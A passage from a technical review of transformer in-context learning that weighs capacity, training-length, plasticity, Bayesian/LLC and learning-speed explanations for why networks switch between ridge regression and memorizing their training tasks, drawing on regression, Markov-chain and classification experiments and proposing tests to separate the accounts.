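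Besides storing the tasks, a transformer that implements dMMSE has to score each task for every context and then average the tasks using those scores. Two layers may be too few to do this accurately for a long list.

A network with room for only 128 of 362 training tasks could still memorize 128 and use something like ridge for the rest, which would lower its training loss. Limited capacity therefore explains partial memorization more easily than it explains a complete lack of memorization.

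### Too little training

The crossover may lie beyond the end of the run. The main evidence against this is that the critical times near the threshold, for M from 182 to 724, fall within the first 40,000 steps, which left more than 100,000 steps for a move towards dMMSE.

But the critical time marks only the start of the move toward dMMSE, and that move also slows as M grows. The critical time with 256 tasks was only twice that with 128. The network with 128 tasks finished near dMMSE, but the one with 256 was still between the two solutions 120,000 steps after its critical time. An early critical time is therefore weaker evidence against under-training than it first appears.

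The compression formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the possible delay. With the illustrative numbers used earlier (α = 0.5 and β = 0.3), a network trained on 362 tasks would take nearly four times as many steps to get halfway to dMMSE as one trained on 128. If the network with 128 tasks took 40,000 steps, the one with 362 would take about 150,000, which is the length of the whole run.

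### Loss of plasticity

Later training steps may also have less effect than earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest there may be a "critical period" early in training when networks follow something like the Bayesian tradeoff, after which they would follow it more slowly or become harder to change.

The evidence for this is a rough coincidence in timing. As M increases, the critical time moves later, and near the threshold it begins to overlap with the LLC decline that occurs in every network. That decline may reflect a weight collapse like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' smaller network. Such a collapse could make it hard for the network to change further.

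The learning rate peaks at step 50,000, shortly after these critical times, so the timing alone is not enough to show that weight collapse is the cause. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were also still improving at the end of training, so they had not lost all ability to change.

### A difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference

A network with enough capacity, time and plasticity to leave ridge might still stay there because gradient training does not follow the posterior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ridge's persistence may be unsurprising once the true principles of training are known. Until then, this explanation yields no predictions of its own.

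Gradient noise is one possible reason that ridge persists. In Bayesian inference, the preference for lower loss strengthens as n grows. In gradient training, the random choice of batches keeps disturbing the parameters, and at a constant learning rate this disturbance need not fade. If the noise acts like a fixed temperature, the effective sample size eventually stops growing. Ridge would then persist, however long training continued, at any M whose crossover required a larger effective sample size.

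### Memorization continues above the threshold

Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks can keep moving towards memorization even while they behave mostly like ridge. In regression with eight dimensions, they tracked each network's relative distance, which is 0 at ridge and 1 at dMMSE. With 256 and 512 tasks, the networks generalized for all 100,000 steps, but their relative distance kept rising.

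They present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, who had concluded that extra training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge. The 2023 experiments measured the absolute distance to ridge, which can shrink while the relative distance grows. The formula is

relative distance = ½ + [(distance to ridge) − (distance to dMMSE)] / [2 × (distance between ridge and dMMSE)].

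Suppose ridge and dMMSE are 1 apart. A network starts 0.60 from ridge and 1.12 from dMMSE, and later it is 0.45 from ridge and 0.89 from dMMSE. It has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.24 to 0.28.

The rise in relative distance is better evidence of memorization than getting closer to dMMSE, which happens whenever a network's expected loss on training sequences falls. If a network near ridge only reduced errors unrelated to the difference between the two solutions, its relative distance would fall. A rise means its predictions have shifted towards dMMSE.

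With 64 tasks, the distance to ridge shrank at first and then grew. Wurgaft and colleagues think networks with more tasks would probably do the same, though perhaps only after very long training. Their result weakens the case that a network moving closer to ridge is not memorizing. It is weaker evidence about the threshold itself, because they did not repeat the 2023 test of adding more data per step. Networks with 256 and 512 tasks might be below the threshold by that test and look like ridge only because the run was short.

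#### Learning-rate annealing

Networks trained at a constant learning rate often stopped short of full memorization, and lowering the rate helped in some runs. Wurgaft and colleagues took the idea of lowering it from simulated annealing, in which a random search is more likely to find the best solution if its temperature falls slowly, though they call the analogy very rough.

The benefit was fragile, and settings that worked in a shorter run could lead to a plateau in a longer one. Still, the result fits the idea that noise at a constant learning rate can stop the move to dMMSE partway. Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so their networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks may have been approaching a plateau instead of slowly finishing the move.

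Annealing is unlikely to remove the threshold altogether, since Raventós and colleagues lowered their learning rate during training and still found one.

#### A limit or a matter of training length

The M above which networks still resemble ridge at the end of training must depend partly on how long they are trained. It is harder to tell whether there is an M above which no amount of training would lead to memorization. In the compression formula, the time to transience approaches infinity as the loss gap approaches zero, but that time is finite for any finite M.

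The 2023 experiments suggest that the threshold depends on more than training length. If the time to transience grows about 2.5-fold each time M doubles, as in the earlier illustration, then training for four times as many steps should raise the threshold nearly threefold. But in the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, the extra steps did not shift it.

### Two thresholds in Markov chains

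*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives evidence for a real limit in a related problem. Its two-layer transformers learned to predict Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The experimenters drew M tables at random before training and kept them fixed.

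A network can generalize by counting which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. It can memorize by working out which of the M chains produced the sequence and using that chain's stored table. All the networks began with a cruder method, predicting from the overall frequency of each state. What they did next depended on M:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, they went straight to memorizing.
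- With more than 94 but fewer than about 7,000, they learned to count transitions and later switched to memorizing.
- With more than about 7,000, they should keep counting transitions indefinitely, according to an extrapolation from the smaller values of M.

#### The lower threshold

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between two circuits, parts of the network that carry out different methods. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, which weakens the other's training signal. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different random seeds, the networks either quickly learned to count transitions or never learned to.

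Two interventions tested this account. Reducing the gradient on the attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size slowed learning of the counting circuit and roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity made memorizing easier to learn and raised the threshold about tenfold.

The gradient intervention is a problem for any account based on loss and LLC alone. It did not change the network's outputs at any parameter setting, so the loss landscape and the LLCs stayed the same, as would a Bayesian posterior. The networks still followed a different path. This is direct evidence that learning speed can determine whether a network reaches the generalizing solution. This evidence does not explain why a network stays there, because the experimenters tested the interventions only on the lower threshold.

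#### The upper threshold

To estimate the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured how long each network counted transitions before its training loss fell below that of the best generalizing predictor, which is impossible without memorizing. The wait grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − M)².

Increasing the number of chains from 3,500 to 5,250 would therefore quadruple the wait, and at 7,000 the wait would become infinite. In the compression formula, by contrast, the wait grows with M but stays finite.

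They also counted how many chains each network memorized, meaning chains on which its loss was at least 0.001 lower than the generalizing predictor's. They chose this margin because the losses of networks trained on fresh chains typically varied by about that much. Above about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the fraction fell steadily as M grew. Extending the line gives zero at about 5,000 chains, reasonably close to the estimate of 7,000.

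Both estimates are extrapolations. The networks' loss was still falling gradually at high M, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks might memorize if trained long enough. The memorized fractions are also extrapolated from curves fitted to the training runs. A network could also memorize many chains slightly while staying within the 0.001 margin on each.

If the upper threshold is real, the cause is probably capacity. The experimenters traced the memorizing circuit and found that it summarizes the sequence in a single vector that identifies the chain. Later layers use this vector to produce the right probabilities. When the experimenters replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the other chain's probabilities.

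Gibson and colleagues then built a simplified model of this circuit. It outperformed the generalizing predictor until the number of chains reached a threshold, which grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector for lengths up to about 100. Removing one layer from the part that reads the vector lowered the threshold tenfold. They did not run the same test on the full transformer.

The fraction of chains the network memorizes falls to zero as the list of M chains gets longer. The network apparently becomes worse at storing any chain, perhaps because it has to tell the chain apart from more alternatives. If it simply had room for a fixed number of chains, the fraction would shrink as 1/M and never reach zero.

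### From Markov chains to regression

The overall pattern is similar in regression, but a capacity limit is much more plausible for the Markov networks, because each chain has 90 free probabilities while a regression task in eight dimensions has only eight numbers. The table compares the amount of data to store at the threshold with the size of each network. The parameter counts for the second and third networks are rough.

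| Network | Parameters | Threshold | Numbers to store | Parameters per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, regression, 2 layers | 2.65 million | 256 to 362 tasks | 2,000 to 2,900 | 900 to 1,300 |
| Raventós and colleagues, regression, 8 layers | 1.6 million | 16,384 to 32,768 tasks | 131,000 to 262,000 | 6 to 12 |
| Gibson and colleagues, Markov chains, 2 layers | 91,000 | About 7,000 chains | 630,000 | 0.15 |

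The Markov network could not have stored 7,000 tables accurately. At 256 chains, where memorization first becomes incomplete, it has about four parameters for each number it would have to store. The 2023 regression network has a similar ratio at its threshold, so limited capacity could plausibly be the cause there too.

The two-layer regression network has about a hundred times as many parameters per number. It is larger than the 2023 network but has a far lower threshold, so the number of parameters cannot explain both. Depth might explain both, since removing a layer had a large effect in the simplified Markov model. The two regression experiments also differed in noise, training schedule and the definition of the threshold.

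It would be worth testing whether transformers trained on regression memorize only some of their tasks. If the networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks had done this, their loss would vary a lot from task to task. The variation should be smaller if they blended ridge and dMMSE equally on every task, or if their learning had slowed down. Carroll and colleagues' analysis of predictions cannot distinguish these cases because it uses sequences from the root task.

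### Two senses of "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian", meaning that the network's predictions do not use the prior given by its training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues use "non-Bayesian pre-training" in a different sense, to mean that training fails to follow the posterior over the network's parameters. A network can make non-Bayesian in-context predictions even if its training follows this posterior. If the network lacks the capacity for dMMSE, or has not seen enough data to overcome dMMSE's complexity, a Bayesian posterior over its parameters would also favour ridge. Training would be non-Bayesian only if the network lost plasticity or if gradient training differed substantively from Bayesian inference.

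Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes about the learner. A learner that favours simple solutions and gathers evidence slowly can rationally prefer ridge, even though dMMSE has a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under those assumptions, except for the plateaus at a constant learning rate. But they fitted their model's parameters to the networks' behaviour, so the good fit shows that a Bayesian description works, not that training carries out Bayesian inference.

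### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would start a network at the memorizing solution. Carroll and colleagues' nested task lists make this fairly easy. One could take the eight-task network, which memorizes early, and gradually lengthen its list to 362 tasks while training continues. If its loss stayed well below ridge's, limited capacity could not be why ordinary training stays at ridge. The experiment would also provide the missing LLC estimate for dMMSE above the threshold.

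Two further tests would distinguish between the other explanations. One is to switch the network trained on fresh tasks to 64 fixed tasks at different points in training and see whether it can still memorize them after the weights collapse. The other is to train the original 362-task network ten times longer, with and without a falling learning rate.

| Explanation | Lengthen a memorized list to 362 tasks | Switch a ridge network to 64 tasks late in training | Train the 362-task network much longer |
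|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Loses its advantage over ridge | Memorizes | Stays near ridge |
| Too little training | Keeps memorizing | Memorizes | Moves to dMMSE |
| Loss of plasticity | Keeps memorizing if the list grows early enough | Fails, or takes much longer | Stays near ridge |
| Gradient training differs from Bayesian inference | Keeps memorizing | Memorizes | Stays near ridge |

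Success in the first test would be easier to interpret than failure, because a network that could not extend its list might have lost plasticity while learning the earlier tasks. The last explanation covers several mechanisms. If the 362-task network left ridge only when the learning rate fell, gradient noise would be the likely cause. If it stayed at ridge under both schedules, a barrier of high loss might separate the two solutions, or the slope leading away from ridge might be too gentle for training to follow.

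## Explanations based on learning speed rather than complexity

In the Markov-chain experiments, changing how fast one circuit learned changed which solution the network reached, although the loss landscape stayed the same. Speed might also explain why ridge comes before dMMSE, without using a posterior or a measure of complexity. With 64 equally common tasks, every training sequence trains the parts of the network that do regression, but only one in 64 carries information about any particular task. Ridge can then form while the stored task list is still too inaccurate to be useful, and the network moves away from ridge once the list is accurate enough to lower the loss.

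A short calculation shows how it could work. Suppose a network already has a finished ridge circuit and an unfinished memorizing circuit, and blends their predictions as in the compression model, with weight p on the memorizing circuit. Let G be the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE, and let E be the average squared distance between the unfinished circuit's predictions and those of dMMSE. If the two circuits' errors are uncorrelated, the network's excess loss over dMMSE is

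(1 − p)²·G + p²·E,

which is lowest at p = G/(G + E). With G = 1.5, the best p is 0.2 when E is 6, and 0.94 when E is 0.1. The network therefore moves from ridge to dMMSE as its task list improves, with no change in the training objective.

The detailed models of this race are of classification rather than regression. This matters because in most of these classification tasks, both strategies can label every training example correctly.

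### Independent circuits

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) drew M items at random before training and gave each a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each sequence contained 100 labelled items, then repeated one of them without its label. The network had one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network, and could either copy the missing label from the context or recall it from its parameters. It learned to copy when M was far above about 10,000, but when M was far below that, it memorized the labels and never learned to copy.

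They explained this with a simpler model made of two independent circuits whose outputs add. The feedforward part memorizes and the attention part copies. Two numbers describe the copying circuit: q, how strongly attention favours a matching item, and v, how much the attended label counts in the output. Early in training, gradient descent changes them at the rates

dv/dt = (u/K)·(e^q − c·v)

dq/dt = (u/K)·v·e^q.

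Here K is the number of labelled items in the context, c lies between 0 and 1, and u is the average probability that the memorizing circuit alone gives to the wrong label. This probability starts near 1/2 and falls towards zero as the network memorizes. Because u multiplies both rates, memorization slows the copying circuit by leaving it less error to correct.

If the network memorizes nothing, copying takes a time proportional to K·e^(−q₀), where q₀ is the starting value of q. If it memorizes everything before then, copying never develops. The outcome depends on the integral of 2u over all of training, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the time needed to memorize M items. They measured this integral in separate feedforward networks and found it grew as M^0.7. The number of items at which copying takes over should therefore grow as K^(1/0.7), or about K^1.43. The exponent measured in the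 original transformer was 1.41.

This is the strongest evidence for a speed explanation in any of these settings, because the speeds were measured independently. Without such measurements, saying that the network learned something first because it learned it faster is close to a tautology. The same measurements are also evidence against a capacity limit, since the feedforward networks could memorize 50,000 items, well above the threshold.

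#### Why copying fades

Once the network can copy, its loss in the simplified model is approximately

r·e^(−v) + (ρ/2)·v²,

where r reflects the error that the memorizing circuit leaves and ρ is the strength of weight decay on v. The best v satisfies v·e^v = r/ρ. With ρ = 0.001, it is 5.2 when r = 1 but only 0.57 when r = 0.001. As memorization improves, the copying circuit brings less benefit and weight decay shrinks it. Without weight decay, v keeps growing and copying never fades. In the full transformer, too, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the fading only when they regularized the attention part more heavily than the feedforward part.

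Carroll and colleagues saw ridge-like behaviour fade without weight decay, so regularization cannot be necessary for transience in regression. Ridge could still come first because it is learned faster. In the classification task, once a network can recall every label, keeping its copying circuit does not raise the loss, so something other than the loss has to remove the circuit. In regression, ridge and dMMSE disagree on training sequences, so any remaining contribution from ridge raises the loss.

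### Common and rare items

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the memorizing strategy an advantage in accuracy, which makes its model closer to regression. For each input, a gate chooses between a predictor that looks up the item in a stored table and one that averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to similar items.

After n appearances of an item with C possible labels, the lookup predictor's excess error is about

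((C − 1)/2)·(log n)/n.

The context predictor's error has a floor, because attention in this model cannot focus sharply enough to ignore irrelevant labels completely. For example, with two possible labels and eight context items, one of which has an irrelevant label, the floor is about 0.02 at one of the paper's settings for attention sharpness. By the formula above, the lookup predictor reaches that error after an item has appeared about 120 times. That takes about 1,200 sequences for an item that occurs in one sequence out of 10, and about 1.2 million for an item that occurs in one out of 10,000. The network should therefore rely on the context for rare items long after it has memorized common ones.

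The gate has to learn which predictor is better. Chan and colleagues analyse this through regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. They prove that if the update rules for the gate and the table each have regret that grows more slowly than the number of examples, the whole model's regret does too. Its average loss then approaches that of the best choice between the two predictors.

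Transformers trained on synthetic data and on handwritten characters behaved as the model predicts. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data, which reduced its ability to learn from context. But when both predictors could reach the same accuracy, in-context learning sometimes persisted, and their theory does not explain when it should fade.

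### Strategies that share circuits

In both models, the two strategies compete and use separate parts of the network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategies can also share parts. They simplified the handwritten-character task from the 2023 study of transient in-context learning to two labelled images per context, and used a two-layer transformer with no feedforward layers. In-context learning again appeared and then faded, replaced by a hybrid strategy in which the network recalled an image's label from its parameters, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

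The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the experimenters put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The switch happened in the first layer, where attention heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one.

When trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if its second layer was copied from a network that had finished learning the hybrid and then kept fixed. In-context learning was therefore not fast on its own in this architecture. Learning the slower hybrid strategy helped it form by producing a second layer that both strategies could use.

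Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a toy loss:

(E_G + μ)·E_M + α·|g|²·|m|²,

where

E_G = |g\*⊗r\*⊗s\* − g⊗r⊗s|² and E_M = |m\*⊗r\*⊗s\* − m⊗r⊗s|².

Only the generalizing strategy uses the vector g, and only the memorizing strategy uses m, while both use r and s. Starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. If r and s are near zero, changing g has almost no effect, so progress on the shared vectors helps both strategies.

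In the simulation, m had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made the memorizing strategy slower, so the generalizing strategy formed first. But when μ is positive, only a perfect memorizing strategy can bring the first term to zero. The second term, which penalizes keeping both g and m, then pushes g back to zero.

If μ = 0, neither strategy has an advantage in final loss, and the faster one should persist. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the relevant context image identical to the image being classified, which made in-context matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

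Nobody has demonstrated this kind of sharing between ridge and dMMSE. Networks trained on a fresh task for every sequence have no task list to memorize and still learn ridge, so learning ridge does not require a memorizing circuit, although one might speed it up.

### Sequences per task in the regression experiments

If memorizing a task takes a fixed number of sequences from that task, the departure from ridge should come after a total number of sequences proportional to M. The critical times reported by Carroll and colleagues fit this surprisingly well:

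| Tasks (M) | Critical time (steps) | Sequences seen | Sequences per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 2.6 million | 164,000 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 3.3 million | 102,000 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 9.4 million | 147,000 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 15.1 million | 118,000 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 30.4 million | 119,000 |

The total rises almost twelvefold, while the number per task stays within a factor of two. The lowest value in this range of M is 73,000, for 46 tasks.

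The learning-rate warm-up may partly explain this regularity. If each step is weighted by its learning rate, training per task rises about eightfold from 16 to 256 tasks. In the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, the number of sequences per task when the network came closest to ridge roughly halved each time M quadrupled. Nguyen and Reddy's memorization time also grew more slowly than the number of items. Data per task clearly matters, but these experiments don't establish a single law for how much.

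A shortage of information cannot explain such large numbers. Least squares can estimate a task from one sequence of 16 pairs, with a squared error of about 2% of the task's squared length. An ideal learner could therefore compile an accurate list of tasks from a few sequences of each, far fewer than 100,000. If learning speed is the explanation, the slow part must be building circuits that store and use the list, and Chan and colleagues' statistical error rates do not describe that process.

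### Learning speed in linear attention

Regression theory describes the ridge-like side of the race in more detail. Most exact results concern linear attention. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the training of one such layer on a fixed list of M regression tasks. In their model, the strength a that the layer develops along each input direction follows

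da/dt = 2ηM·s²·a·(1 − a/a∞),

where η is the learning rate, s is the variance of the inputs in that direction, and a∞ is the final strength. Time t counts passes through the task list. Each pass contains M updates, all of which act on the same a, so the number of updates needed does not depend on M. Gibson and colleagues likewise found that, above the lower threshold, the number of Markov chains did not affect how soon networks learned the general method.

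The factor s² means that the layer learns a direction with twice the variance four times as fast. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that the sequence of stages also depends on how the layer represents its weights. With separate key and query matrices, the loss falls in steps as the network performs regression on more of the inputs' principal components. If the two matrices are merged into one, the loss falls in one abrupt drop.

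*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives an approximate growth law for the separate matrices. If k is the size of a head's key vector along one of these directions, then dk/dt = s²k². If k starts at k₀, it grows explosively at about t = 1/(s²k₀), so a head that starts half as large takes twice as long to reach that point. Carroll and colleagues' inputs have the same variance in every direction, so under this law only differences in starting size would separate the stages.

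#### Shared directions before specific ones

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks drawn from two Gaussian families that vary along partly overlapping sets of directions. It shows that gradient training of linear attention first learns the directions common to both families and then quickly learns those specific to each.

The variances explain the order. If each of two families has variance 1/r along r directions, an equal mixture has variance 1/r along the shared directions but only 1/(2r) along the others. Training time depends mainly on the number of shared directions. A transformer with the GPT-2 architecture also left its initial plateau sooner when trained on tasks from overlapping families than on tasks from one Gaussian covering all the same directions.

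The theorem does not cover ridge regression and the task list, although they also seem to be a case of shared and specific structure. Each family in the theorem contains infinitely many task vectors, and a network can learn a family's directions without memorizing any individual vector.

#### What linear attention cannot represent

A single layer of linear attention cannot implement dMMSE, because its prediction is proportional to the labels in the context. If every label doubles, so does the prediction. For the earlier example with tasks +1 and −1, the dMMSE estimate is

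t̂ = tanh(Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / σ²).

To weight tasks by how well they fit the data, a network needs a nonlinear function of the labels. For instance, with a single example at x = 1 and σ² = 0.125, increasing the label tenfold from 0.06 to 0.6 only raises the estimate from 0.45 to 1.00.

Proportionality also means that the layer's expected loss depends on the task list only through the average of ttᵀ. Linear attention therefore has the same expected loss on fresh Gaussian tasks as on any list with zero mean and the same variance as the Gaussian in every direction. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves that, from a suitable starting point, a linear attention layer trained on a finite list converges to the best solution it can represent. That solution matches the optimal predictor only when the context is very long and stored tasks no longer help.

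The random-feature network of Turnbull and Simon is a better test, because it first approached ridge and later specialized. Its squared error is a quadratic function of the weights it trains. Under gradient descent, the error along a direction with curvature h shrinks as exp(−h·t), so directions with higher curvature settle first. A quadratic loss has no separate local minima, so a tradeoff between the LLCs of two minima cannot explain the shift from ridge to specialization, but differences in learning speed can. Transformers could still work differently, but transient ridge does not require two competing minima.

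### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Varying how often each task appears, with M fixed, would do little to distinguish the speed explanation from the LLC account, because their predictions are almost the same. Carroll and colleagues always sampled tasks uniformly. If speed decides the outcome, the network should memorize common tasks first and stay near ridge for longer on rare ones. The LLC account predicts the same order. Suppose that storing a task adds b to the LLC and reduces the loss by g on sequences from that task, which make up a fraction f of the data. The posterior favours storing the task once the amount of data, n, is large enough that n/log n exceeds b/(f·g), so halving f slightly more than doubles the data needed. If memorization instead takes a fixed number of sequences per task, halving f exactly doubles the data needed, and the difference would be hard to detect.

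The contrast is clearer when training starts from a memorizing network. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched them to the standard data. Networks switched early still went through a phase of in-context learning, but those switched after the hybrid had fully formed did not. A speed account predicts this result, because once the memorizing circuit has formed, little error remains to train anything else.

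A posterior does not depend on where training started. If n counted only the sequences seen since the switch, the posterior would favour a simpler generalizing solution for a while, even if the network had already memorized. The result is therefore evidence against treating training as a series of samples from the posterior. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the LLC shapes the path from a random start, because a barrier of high loss could stop gradient training from following the posterior. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on regression.

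The accounts also differ on why networks trained on very few tasks skip ridge. The LLC account is that dMMSE is simpler than ridge at low M, while the speed account is that the network memorizes a short list of tasks before ridge can form. Researchers could test this by slowing down the memorization of a four-task list without changing the loss landscape. The network should then pass through ridge only if the speed account is right. They would first have to identify the parameters that store the list, which nobody has done for these regression transformers.

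### Speed as the way complexity affects training

The two accounts may partly describe the same process at different levels. Carroll and colleagues present their explanation as higher-level than those based on the classification models. In several of those models, the faster strategy is also the simpler one. Nguyen and Reddy's copying circuit learns only two numbers, while their memorizing circuit must store a label for every item. In Singh and colleagues' toy loss, the slower strategy's vector has eight times as many entries as the faster one's. Networks might reach low-complexity solutions first because fewer parameters have to reach the right values, which would give a concrete mechanism for "dynamic internal model selection".

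In the random-feature network, the Bayesian posterior mean learns directions in the same order as gradient descent, highest curvature first, but the LLC does not determine this order. With a Gaussian prior of precision ρ, the posterior mean recovers a fraction nh/(nh + ρ) of the solution along a direction with curvature h, and this fraction grows with h.

But low complexity does not always mean fast learning, as the comparison of w² with w⁴ showed. The LLC describes the loss very close to a finished solution, while speed depends on the slope along the whole path from the starting point. Starting parameters can also matter. Near the threshold in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, about 250 runs with different random seeds split into networks that learned to copy and networks that never did. In their model, the split occurs because q₀ affects learning time exponentially. Neither term of the free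 energy formula can account for this split or the one in the cheese experiment.

Researchers could test which account better explains the timing in regression by measuring the speeds of generalization and memorization separately. Networks trained on fresh tasks show how quickly ridge forms. To measure memorization alone, researchers could train networks, each with a different value of M, to predict the label from a task's index and an input, with no examples. If these two speeds predicted the critical times of ordinary networks, the LLC would not be needed to explain when the switch happens.
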